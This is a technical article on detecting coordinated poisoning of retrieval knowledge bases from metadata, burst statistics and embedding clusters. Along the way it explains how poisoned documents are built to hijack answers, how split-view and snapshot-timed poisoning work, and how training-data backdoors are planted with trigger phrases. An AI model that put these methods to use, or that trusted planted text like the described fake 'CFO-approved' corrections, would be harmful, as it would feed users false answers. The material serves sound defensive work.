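# Detecting coordinated poisoning of AI knowledge bases from metadata

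## How a coordinated poisoning campaign works and what traces it leaves

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search a collection of documents, called a knowledge base, and pass the most relevant ones to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. A company's knowledge base might contain wiki pages, support tickets and financial reports, while a public search assistant might draw on a large part of the web. RAG lets a model use recent or private material that wasn't in its training data. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the knowledge base some influence over the answers.

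An attacker poisons a knowledge base by planting documents that lead the system to give a false answer the attacker has chosen. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who can publish pages but cannot alter the user's question or the search software. A campaign is a set of several poisoned documents that one party plants for the same purpose.

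No software reliably checks documents for truth, which would be the natural defense against poisoning. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), a security firm's review of one open-source RAG chatbot, accepts that any useful system will index some misleading text and that no algorithm can judge content flawlessly. But a campaign's documents have a common origin, which may show in when they arrive, who submits them, how closely they resemble one another and how they link together. Software can measure all of these without judging whether a claim is true.

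### Three planted documents

A small laboratory test from March 2026 shows the whole sequence. It was published by Amine Raji, whom the conference AGNTCon + MCPCon lists as founder of a Swedish AI security advisory. Raji also answered questions about it on Hacker News in *Document poisoning in RAG systems* (aminerj, 2026). Raji started with a knowledge base of five documents, one of which gave a company's true revenue as $24.7M, and added three fabricated documents that gave it as $8.3M. The system then reported false financial data 95% of the time, according to daily.dev's summary of Raji's article.

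Raji explains that the model received the passage with the true figure, $24.7M, but the fabricated passages described that figure as a known error, using phrases like "CFO-approved correction" and "board-verified restatement". The genuine document was a plain financial summary with no such marks of authority. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, and a stronger one might have flagged the contradiction. Raji had not tried a reasoning model.

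Raji called the ratio of three added documents to five existing ones the best case for the attacker. One forum reader said that adding three documents to a library of five to change one answer is not an attack, just the system working as intended. That is a fair comment on the scale. Another reader asked how an outsider would get documents in. Raji answered that many systems automatically take in web pages, news feeds and user uploads, and that inside a company, "write access" can extend to anyone who can edit a wiki page or submit a support ticket.

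Raji also noticed that the three documents arrived simultaneously, were close together in embedding space (explained below) and referred to one another, and argued that a system could detect this pattern before using the documents. A check that used only embeddings cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 20%. However, a single command runs the attack in Raji's lab, so the simultaneous arrival is weak evidence of how a real attacker would pace a campaign.

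### From document to answer

RAG systems usually split documents into chunks, often about a paragraph long, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. *RAGPoison* (2025), a demonstration by the security company Snyk, splits *Alice in Wonderland* into 179 sections and represents each as 384 numbers. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a 384-dimensional space. Embedding models are trained to place texts with similar meanings near one another in this space.

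A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they point at right angles. Some systems skip the division and use a · b itself.

When a user asks a question, the system embeds the question too and scores every stored text against it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of text T for question Q as Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the programs that embed questions and texts, and Sim is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity. The system then pastes the k highest-scoring texts, called the top-k, into the model's prompt with an instruction to answer from them; k is often five.

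That formula does not include a text's age, authorship or truth. A text reaches the model by resembling the question, so even in a knowledge base of millions of texts, it only has to outscore the few others on the same subject.

### Five documents per question

PoisonedRAG was the first attack to exploit this systematically, and most later work uses it as a baseline. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the knowledge base or query the language model. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then needs a text that ranks in the top k for that question (the retrieval condition) and leads a model that reads it to give the false answer (the generation condition).

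The conditions can conflict, because a bare copy of the question would rank very high but supply no answer. The researchers therefore build each text from two parts. They first ask GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a model to give the false answer. They test the passage and ask again if it fails; two or three requests are usually enough. In the basic version of the attack, they then put the question itself in front of the passage so that the text closely matches the question. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer "Tim Cook", the text is the question followed by a short news-like item about Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

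They planted five such texts per question in a knowledge base of 2,681,468 honest texts from Wikipedia. The system retrieved five texts for each question, of which about 4.8 on average were planted, and it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. Both the question and the persuasive passage in each planted text contributed. Texts with only the question filled all five places but produced the false answer just 3% of the time, while texts with only the passage filled about half the places and produced it 69% of the time. Five texts are roughly 0.0002% of that collection, so a defender who monitored only the volume of new material would not notice them.

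The 97% figure needs some discounting because the models tested, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old and the planted texts were very short. *Confundo* (2026) points out that existing attacks work only when the planted text is short enough to avoid being split into chunks. Splitting a longer text can separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that influences the model's answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), who compared 13 attacks and 7 defenses, measured a 62% success rate for the same basic attack on the same questions with GPT-4o-mini. The rate fell to 11% and 3% on versions of the test with more correct documents in the knowledge base.

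PoisonedRAG used five poisoned texts among millions, which suggests that poisoning a mature collection does not take proportionally more documents, contrary to what Raji wrote. The attacker has to compete with honest documents that answer the same question, and even an enormous knowledge base may hold only one or two of those for an obscure question. Popular subjects are probably much better protected than niche ones.

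### Fewer documents, and why a campaign might still use several

Much of the later work has tried to use fewer poisoned documents. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) uses two per attack: a mostly harmless "sleeper" that ties ordinary topics to the attacker's subject, and a "trigger" that carries the harmful instructions. Thornton gave five newer models the pair along with five legitimate documents, testing 15 scenarios per model. The attack succeeded in 46.7% of cases with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. Those rates apply only when the search has already returned both documents. An ordinary embedding search over 67,941 security forum posts returned both in only 38% of attempts. Thornton's two sample texts also open with nearly the same sentence, a similarity that a detector could measure.

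Other attacks need only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to a single text per question, and *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes the refined version of that text as reading like a natural encyclopedia entry. *One Shot Dominance* also needs only one document, even for questions that require linking several facts, and advises against multi-document attacks partly because they are poorly hidden. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov show that one "blocker" document can stop a system from answering a question.

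A detector that relies on signs of coordination will miss an attack that uses only one document. How serious this limit is depends on how often real attackers work that way. *DenialRAG* (2026), itself a single-document attack, argues that this is the realistic case, because an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or create one page but not control several. But it also grants that five paraphrased texts raise the chance of retrieval. On a public wiki, an attacker who can open an account can often open several.

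An attacker may also want to corrupt the answers to many questions. Even at one document per question, changing the answers to 50 questions takes 50 documents. These need not resemble one another, because each targets a different question, but they still share an origin. Such a campaign might leave strong traces in account and timing records and almost none in embedding space. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) addresses a related problem for attackers, that highly effective poisoned documents may be easy to identify by their unnatural phrasing, repetition or blunt claims. It presents an attack distributed over several documents.

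### Poisoning a training corpus is a different attack

The figure of 250 documents that often comes up in discussions of poisoning is from research on training corpora (the text a model learns from), not on the documents a model looks up later. Davies and Gal (2025) announced the study that October, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, as joint work between their Oxford group, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

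The researchers trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular phrase. In this case, the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Anthropic reports that 100 documents did not reliably work on any model, while 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviors.

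The 250 documents give a model a lasting behavior that any user can set off with the trigger, whereas PoisonedRAG's five change the answer to one question, and only while they remain in the knowledge base. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't show that knowledge bases are 50 times easier to poison. In both cases, the attacker needs a small absolute number of documents, and adding clean text does not by itself dilute their effect.

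For detection, the difference in timing matters more than the difference in counts. The operator of a knowledge base can log each document when it arrives, hold it for review, and delete it later with immediate effect. A developer who trains a model on web text may know little more about a page than its address and collection date, and cannot remove an individual document from the finished model. Metadata is therefore richer and more useful for knowledge bases than for training data.

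### Three kinds of evidence

Raji's observations about arrival, clustering and cross-reference rest on different kinds of evidence, and an attacker would have to fake or avoid each in a different way.

A document's metadata records its arrival time, the account that submitted it, its source and its edit history. These records are separate from the text, so rewriting the text does not change them. How far they can be trusted depends on who made them. A server sets the arrival time from its own clock, but an author field may hold whatever the submitter typed. Even a genuine record can mislead. One reader of Raji's thread proposed admitting only documents that trace back to a named person, and another replied that an attacker can phish an employee and submit under that employee's name.

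A campaign that plants two or more documents can leave links between them, such as one page citing another or the same account having written both. In Raji's test, the planted documents all referred to one another. These cross-references probably help an attack by making each document seem independently supported. If so, an attacker who drops them to avoid notice loses that benefit. Shared accounts offer no such benefit and are easy to avoid.

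Embedding geometry covers the distances between documents in embedding space and the clusters they form. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets and found that the planted documents were closer to one another than to the honest documents in 896 of them. In 862, a standard clustering method put all the retrieved planted documents into one group. This is to be expected in attacks that follow the PoisonedRAG pattern, because all five texts begin with the same question and assert the same answer. The figures describe attackers who did not try to spread their documents out.

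Embedding geometry is only partly metadata, because an embedding is computed from a document's words and an attacker can move it by changing them. Raji argued that the signal "doesn't require reading the content at all", which is true in that nobody has to interpret the claims. Documents that contradict each other can also sit close together. A sentence that puts revenue at $24.7M and one that puts it at $8.3M use almost the same words, and most embedding models would place them near each other. A cluster of documents about the company's revenue could easily include the accurate one, and geometry can't show which one that is.

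### Honest people coordinate too

Suppose the company in Raji's test really had misstated its revenue. The finance department would issue a correction, the board would publish a note endorsing it, and someone would update the summary for staff. The three documents would appear within hours of each other, use similar language, cite one another, and call the old figure an error. This honest correction would look the same as the attack on every trace Raji listed, and blocking it would leave the system giving out the wrong number.

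Restatements are rare, but benign coordination in general is not. A product launch brings a batch of pages from one team on one day, all about the same product and linked to one another. Another of Raji's readers gave the example of a collection of interviews in which Richard Stallman, the free-software advocate, would repeatedly insist that Linux is properly called GNU/Linux. Those passages would cluster tightly because Stallman has been making the same point for decades. Even a single book can set off a poorly designed detector: the 179 sections of *Alice in Wonderland* enter a knowledge base at the same moment, with the same source and style. Grouping chunks by their parent document easily removes that last case. The restatement and the launch are harder to handle because the documents are separate and their writers did act together.

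So these traces are evidence of coordination, but showing deception requires more. Part of the missing evidence may be how unusual the activity is. Twenty new pages in an afternoon would be unusual for a wiki that normally gains two a week, but not for a news archive that gains thousands a day. Similarly, a cluster that would stand out among encyclopedia articles may be routine among product manuals. Judging this requires a history of honest activity in the particular knowledge base, which a collection of five documents cannot provide.

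## What to record when a document arrives

An operator can build a history of honest activity only from records made as documents arrive, because much of the information disappears or becomes unreliable within months. Nine fields provide most of the information needed to detect coordination.

| Field | Use | Who sets it | Can an attacker forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time first seen | Finding bursts of arrivals | The operator's server clock | Not without breaking into the server |
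| Time claimed in the document | Comparing with the time first seen | The writer | Yes, by typing a different date |
| Writer and account age | Grouping documents by origin | The site that issues the account | Not the age, but old accounts can change hands |
| Source domain and registration date | Spotting new or recently sold sites | The domain registry | Not the date, but old domains are for sale |
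| Ingestion route (crawler, upload, form) | Comparing a document with others of its kind | The ingestion software | Rarely, though an attacker may choose the route |
| Edit history | Seeing what changed, when and by whom | The site that hosts the page | Only on a site the attacker runs |
| Content hash | Detecting later changes and exact copies | The operator | No |
| Outgoing links | Tracing links between documents | The writer | Yes, by adding or leaving out links |
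| Embedding-model version | Keeping distances comparable | The operator | Not without breaking into the system |

A gap between a document's claimed date and the date it was first seen is useful but weak evidence of backdating. A page dated 2023 may first appear in 2026 only because the crawler hadn't found it earlier.

An attacker can control some metadata fields without forging them. For example, an attacker who cannot change the operator's clock can still wait a week between submissions. Domain age can also mislead, because many sites publish text written by strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. A comment planted on a twenty-year-old newspaper site arrives with the newspaper's domain and registration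 date. When a page has more than one writer, the record therefore needs to identify the writer of each passage as well as the site's owner.

Wikis already keep much of this. An export of the Debian Wiki's *Main Page* (2026) lists each revision's number, the previous revision's number, a timestamp, a username, an edit comment, a size and a hash. It omits the account's age, which an operator would have to look up separately.

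### Pages that change after someone has listed them

Looking these facts up later, once an answer seems wrong, often fails because the web has changed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit such changes in datasets of captioned images. The makers of these datasets published lists of web addresses instead of the images, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some addresses belonged to domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy those domains and serve different images to later users. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content at the same address.

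At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. Another list, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to collect, and when it was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Six of the datasets they studied have since published hashes of their images. Three others released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, did not. DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION's five-billion-image list, also consists of web addresses, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

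A changed hash is a reason to look at a document again, but it is poor evidence of an attack, because pages also change for harmless reasons. In one dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would have discarded about three in five of those still online, many of which site owners had probably just resized or re-encoded.

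Carlini and colleagues got a more specific signal by looking for domains where the images had changed and the registry showed a recent purchase. In the same dataset, they found one such domain, which belonged to a domain trader serving advertisements. When they compared exact hashes, they found two more, but both were false alarms in which the registration had lapsed and the owner was the same. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

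A knowledge base is less exposed than these datasets because it normally stores its own copy of each text. A change on the web has no effect until the crawler returns, and the operator can then keep both versions, each with its own hash and arrival time. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and other agencies, similarly recommends hashing and signing data at ingestion and logging changes in a signed, append-only ledger.

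### Edits timed to land before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment seldom reaches a training dataset. But Wikipedia's official snapshots, which dataset makers used, ran on a public schedule. They started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in order of ID number, at a nearly steady speed. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could estimate when a snapshot would reach article i:

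tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t₀,prev is the start of the previous one, and tᵢ,prev is when the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot took nine hours to reach the article, the attacker should expect the current one to take about nine hours too. Most estimates were right to within about 30 minutes.

About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, which left enough time for many well-timed edits to get in. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and up to 25.3% in some other languages. The calculation ignores rate limits and IP address bans, which would probably have kept an attacker well below those totals, but a campaign about one subject needs only a few articles.

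The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since changed this process. The new schedule is once a month, on the 1st, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*, an entry on the foundation's public task tracker. The foundation now also publishes exports from a central data table (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, 2025), so an article's place in the old sequence probably doesn't predict when these exports pick up an edit. However, the old system still produces a file of current articles, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2* (2026) records no plan to remove it. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but the date is just as predictable.

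Wikimedia's new XML exports come with SHA-256 hashes, which engineers added in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The hashes can be used to check whether a file has changed since Wikimedia made it, but not whether it already contained a malicious edit.

Any crawler that visits on a schedule has the same weakness. Suppose one copies a public wiki every Sunday at midnight. An attacker edits a page at 11:50 p.m. and a volunteer reverts it at 12:20 a.m., but the knowledge base serves the false version for a week. The wiki's edit history contains both the edit and the reversal, so an operator who stored the revision number and fetched the history again on Monday would see that the copied version had been reverted. Holding new text back for a day would also help.

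### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes that every document entering a government knowledge base carry a signed record with six parts:

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

The hash h covers the text after the software strips out hidden characters. The source is s, and τ is its trust score, from 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material to 1.0 for federal law. The key's identifier is k, the time is t, and σ is the signature over h, s and t. Altering the text, source or time invalidates the signature. But the signer supplies the time and could enter a false one, so operators still need to record when they first saw the document.

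Patil tested the system with 63 attack documents, 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions. With no defense, attacks using unsigned documents succeeded on 13.0% of questions and attacks using forged signatures on 8.0%. Checking signatures cut both rates to zero but made no difference against attackers with valid keys. An insider with a valid key still succeeded on 8.0% of questions, and attackers who had valid keys and also knew how the system worked still succeeded on 11.0%.

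The full version of RAGShield also stopped these attacks, but by comparing each new document's embedding with those of trusted documents, which checks content. Patil's test collection was tiny and the signatures were simulated. The full version also kept its perfect score across a wide range of settings, which suggests the test was too easy to show how well it would work in a real deployment.

RAGShield failed when an insider edited existing documents instead of adding new ones. Patil replaced 20 passages with copies that differed by one number, such as 1789 for 1788, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The embedding checks ran only on new documents, and the edited passages had almost the same embeddings as the originals anyway. Patil points out that a stored hash would catch all of these edits, but an operator would still need the edit history to find out who made them.

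RAGShield borrows from SLSA, a standard for recording how a program was built, but two software incidents from 2026 show that malicious packages can carry valid signatures. On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious package files on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, all with valid signed records. They had run their code inside the legitimate publishing process and taken its credential from memory (SLSA, 2026). The records correctly named the project and the process that had published the files. Three weeks later, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), a compromised maintainer account led to the release of more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages, again with valid records.

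A phished employee's account would have the same effect on a company's knowledge base. Signatures still help because they block the easiest attacks and make the writer field reliable enough for counting documents by writer. If an attacker signs twenty documents with one stolen key, the shared key links them. Ordinary logs can also help. Both publishing runs in the May attack ended with the status "failure", and SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

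### Changes to the collection itself

Someone with administrative access can delete an honest document, or point the system at a different folder, without submitting anything. *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering*, a detection rule from the search and security company Elastic, covers such changes in Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. It alerts the first time in a set period that an account adds or deletes documents, starts an ingestion job, or alters a data source.

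Amazon's logs leave out direct additions and deletions of documents unless the operator turns that logging on. By default, an operator would see someone redirect a folder but would not see someone add five documents directly. Elastic considers direct addition the main route for poisoning. Elastic's detection rule produces false alarms during planned updates and automated deployments, so Elastic advises checking each alert against change requests. The rule would miss poisoning through a stolen account that routinely adds documents every day.

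### Two example records

A hypothetical manufacturer of home routers runs a support assistant whose knowledge base takes in web pages. Two pages about resetting a password arrive on the same day.

| Field | Honest page | Planted page |
|---|---|---|
| Time first seen | March 10, 2026, 09:14 | March 10, 2026, 14:02 |
| Time claimed | March 9, 2026 | June 2, 2023 |
| Writer or submitter | Forum account opened in 2019 | Submission account opened February 26, 2026 |
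| Source domain | Repair forum, registered 2011 | Hobby site, registered 2009, sold February 20, 2026 |
| Ingestion route | Weekly crawl | Public "suggest a page" form |
| Edit history | Two revisions by the same writer | None available |
| Content hash | 7c1e… | e40b… |
| Outgoing links | The manufacturer's manual | Two pages not yet in the knowledge base |
| Embedding model | Version 3 | Version 3 |

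The planted page appears to come from the more established site if the operator looks only at registration dates. The sale date weakens that impression, as does comparing the submission records, which shows that the two linked pages arrived from the same account at 14:05 and 14:11. These records give the operator something specific to check, though the explanation may be innocent. For example, a hobbyist may have sold the site to someone who then submitted three of its old articles.

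### How routine maintenance erases the record

Chunking can be the first step that loses metadata. If the system splits the planted page into four chunks and stores only their text and embeddings, it loses the account and arrival time. Each chunk should inherit its parent document's metadata, as chunks inherit trust labels in RAGShield, and carry the parent's identifier so that a detector can group the chunks.

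When an operator re-indexes documents with a new embedding model, the distance between an old embedding and a new one is generally meaningless. Software that rebuilds the index may also overwrite the time a document was first seen with the time of the rebuild.

Suppose the manufacturer moves everything to a new database in August, which stamps each document as it enters. Both example pages, along with 40,000 others, now appear to have arrived on one night from one account, the migration script's. A detector would register a huge false burst, and the real sequence from 14:02 to 14:11 would be lost. Storing the time first seen and the time last indexed in separate fields prevents this, provided software never overwrites the time first seen.

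Even a careful migration can introduce errors. *MediaWiki content history dataset issues*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, lists duplicate page titles in the foundation's new table, and an engineer asks whether records of page deletions are missing. Wikimedia Phabricator also describes a periodic job that compares the table with the source databases and repairs missing or mismatched revisions. Any operator who keeps a copy of someone else's records could run a similar check.

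The loss of source information is probably worst in the memory of AI agents, the notes that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in another. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) find in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current systems have no robust way to track where a note came from. When an agent summarizes a long session, text from web pages mixes with what the user typed. The summarizing model also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a campaign that makes the same claim on several pages is more likely to get it saved. The agent then writes a single note, and nothing links it to those pages unless the software stored their identifiers when it saved the note.

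## Finding bursts of arrivals

The simplest way to use recorded arrival times is to look for bursts, which are periods when more documents arrive than the normal rate explains. The operator divides the collection into topics, estimates how often each topic normally gains a document, counts each topic's arrivals over time windows of several lengths, and flags any count so high that it would rarely occur by chance.

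A clustering program can make the topics by grouping the embeddings of existing documents, and each new document then joins the nearest group. Bursts are much easier to detect in narrow topics. If a topic as broad as home networking gains 20 documents a day on average, it will gain 23 or more on about 28% of days by chance, so three planted documents won't stand out. A topic as narrow as resetting one router's password might gain a document every few months, so three in a day would be conspicuous. Narrow topics help against attacks like PoisonedRAG but not against a campaign that plants one document on each of 50 subjects, so operators should also count arrivals by source domain and by ingestion route.

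A topic's normal rate λ is the number of documents that arrived over some past period, such as a year, divided by the length of that period. The period should leave out the window under test. Quiet topics need an adjustment. If a topic has gained nothing in 100 days, its estimated rate is zero, and a single honest document would look impossible. One remedy is to mix in the average for the whole collection:

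λ = (n + a) / (T + b)

Here n is the number of arrivals in T days, a/b is the average rate across all topics, and a larger b gives that average more weight. If the average is 0.05 documents a day and b is 100 days, then a is 5 and the quiet topic's estimated rate is 0.025 documents a day.

New topics remain a weak point because they have no history. Similarly, organized groups can quickly dominate a new product's first reviews on shopping sites, according to *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026).

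The right window also depends on how documents enter the knowledge base. A crawler that runs every Sunday gives a week's worth of pages nearly the same arrival time, so an hourly count of those pages would mostly measure the crawler's schedule. Hourly windows make sense for uploads and web forms, but for crawled pages the shortest useful window is the interval between crawls.

### The Poisson test

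The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a constant average rate. For a topic with rate λ and a window of length w, the expected count is μ = λw. The chance of at least k arrivals is

P(N ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^j / j!, summing over j from 0 to k − 1

Take a topic that gains 0.2 documents a day, or one every five days. For a one-hour window, μ is 0.2/24, or about 0.0083, and the chance of three or more arrivals is about 1 in 10 million. For a one-day window, μ is 0.2, and the chance is

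1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 0.00115

or about 1 in 870. That sounds rare enough to justify an alarm. But an operator with 10,000 such topics runs the test 10,000 times a day and should expect about 11 false alarms daily, even if arrivals are perfectly random.

| Count that raises an alarm | Chance in one window | Expected false alarms a day across 10,000 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in one day | 1 in 870 | 11 |
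| 4 in one day | 1 in 17,600 | 0.57 |
| 5 in one day | 1 in 443,000 | 0.023 |
| 3 in one hour | 1 in 10 million | 0.023 |

The last row allows for 24 hourly windows per topic, which makes 240,000 tests a day.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard correction for running many tests, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each day and splits it evenly between the daily and hourly windows. A daily count then has to be rarer than 1 in 400,000 (0.025 divided by 10,000 tests) and an hourly count rarer than 1 in 9.6 million. Five documents in a day or three in an hour are rare enough, but the corrected test misses three or four documents spaced over a day. Adding more window lengths would split the 5% further and make each threshold stricter.

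A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of alarms that are false to a level q that the operator chooses. The operator ranks all m tests from the least probable result to the most probable, finds the last rank r at which the probability is no more than rq/m, and flags everything up to that rank. The procedure helps when many topics are under attack at once. For a single small campaign, r is 1 and the rule is the same as Bonferroni's.

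Fixed windows can also split a burst. Documents that arrive at 2:50, 2:58 and 3:05 fall into two clock hours, and neither hour contains all three. A one-hour window that slides along with each arrival would catch them, but it would also catch more groups of arrivals that are close together by chance. When arrivals are rare and the alarm is set at three, sliding the window roughly triples the number of false alarms.

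### Real arrivals come in clumps

All of these figures assume that documents arrive independently, but documents often arrive in groups. Suppose the example topic's 73 documents a year come from about 24 product updates, each of which brings a manual page, a support note and a list of changes. The average is still 0.2 a day, but three documents arrive together every 15 days instead of once every 2.4 years. Ten thousand topics like this would raise more than 600 alarms a day.

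One fix is to replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which lets the underlying rate vary. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, μ, while a negative binomial count's variance is μ + μ²/r, where a smaller r means clumpier arrivals. If daily counts in the example topic have a variance three times their mean, the chance of three or more documents in a day is about 1 in 45. An operator can estimate the variance from past counts, but one topic with 73 documents a year gives only a rough estimate. Pooling similar topics would probably work better.

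Another option is to assume nothing about the distribution. *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* (Ye, Kumar and Akoglu, 2016) sets its alarm threshold with Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution, the probability that a value lands c or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + c²). The resulting threshold is high for small counts. If an operator applied the inequality directly to the example topic, using the Poisson variance and allowing a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, an alarm would require about 45 documents in a day.

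### Kleinberg's burst model

The Poisson test treats each window separately. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) instead uses the whole sequence of gaps between arrivals to work out where a burst begins and ends. Kleinberg wanted to organize a large personal email archive, where messages arrived so unevenly that a simple rule based on short gaps would report many spurious bursts and break long ones into pieces.

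In the basic model, a topic is always in one of two states, normal or bursting. In the normal state, a gap of length x has probability density f₀(x) = α₀e^(−α₀x), where α₀ is the normal arrival rate. The bursting state has the same formula with a higher rate, α₁. The topic switches state with a small probability p before each arrival. Given the gaps x₁ to xₙ, the most likely sequence of states is the one with the lowest cost:

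cost = b ln((1 − p)/p) + Σ −ln f(xₜ)

Here b is the number of switches, and f is f₀ or f₁ depending on the state at that point. The first term penalizes switching, and the second penalizes states that fit the gaps badly.

For the example topic, let α₀ be 0.2 documents a day, α₁ be 24 a day, and p be 0.01. Three documents that arrive half an hour apart leave two short gaps, and assigning both gaps to a burst lowers the total penalty by about 8.6. Entering the burst adds 4.6, so the model detects a burst right after the third document. When arrivals return to normal, leaving the burst adds another 4.6. The combined 9.2 exceeds the 8.6 reduction, so the model reclassifies the three documents as chance arrivals. Four documents at the same spacing would still count as a burst afterward.

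Kleinberg's full model has an unlimited number of states, so it can find short, intense bursts inside long, mild ones. If n gaps span a total time T, the average gap is ĝ = T/n, and state i has the rate sⁱ/ĝ, where s is greater than 1. Moving up from state i to state j carries a penalty of (j − i)γ ln n, and moving down carries none. Kleinberg often sets γ to 1.

That setting can make small campaigns impossible to detect as bursts. Moving up one state lowers the cost by at most ln s per gap, so a burst needs more than γ ln n / ln s gaps to register, however close together the documents are. With a year of history in the example topic (n = 73), s = 2 and γ = 1, a burst needs seven gaps, or eight documents, so PoisonedRAG's five documents would never register. Lowering γ to 0.3 would make three documents enough but would also bring back many of the spurious bursts that Kleinberg wanted to avoid.

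The Poisson test is therefore better for a handful of documents that arrive close together, and Kleinberg's model is better for long campaigns in busy topics. Kleinberg's model requires every gap between arrivals to be greater than zero, so an operator has to group files that share a timestamp before running it. Binder's *bursts* (2022) is a free implementation of the model for the statistical language R.

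### What timing has caught in fake reviews

Much of the evidence on detecting bursts from real campaigns comes from online reviews, where sellers pay groups of people to praise a product and the platform records the date of each review. In *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) studied 210,761 Amazon reviews of software. They divided each product's history into two-week bins, smoothed the counts, and looked for peaks above the product's average. They found 10,251 bursts, involving 4,465 reviewers who had written more than one review.

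Fei and colleagues then linked reviewers who appeared in the same burst and scored them on other behavior, such as unusual ratings, repeated wording and the share of their reviews that Amazon could match to a purchase. The method labeled 508 of the 4,465 reviewers as spammers. Three employees of an online shopping site each examined 50 of these and on average judged 38 to be spammers. They also judged about one in 50 of the reviewers labeled honest to be spammers. Nobody knew which reviewers were actually spammers, and the researchers could not estimate how many the method missed.

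The method labeled only 11% of the reviewers in bursts as spammers, so a burst by itself was weak evidence against any one of them, but it did narrow the search. One burst had seven reviews between September 28 and October 10, 2007, and the method labeled six of the seven reviewers as spammers. Seven reviews is close to the size of a campaign against a knowledge base. But the two-week bins would be too coarse for the example topic, which normally gains 2.8 documents in two weeks.

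In *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2016) tested a detector that used only timestamps. Their data were 2.76 million restaurant reviews by 633,381 users of the Chinese site Dianping, labeled by the site's own spam filter. The distribution of gaps between a user's consecutive reviews had two peaks, at about 12 minutes and 24 days, which a single constant rate of reviewing cannot produce. The researchers therefore modeled each user as switching between an active and an inactive state, much like Kleinberg's two states. They fitted one version of the model to spammers and another to honest users, then classified each remaining user by which version better explained that user's timestamps.

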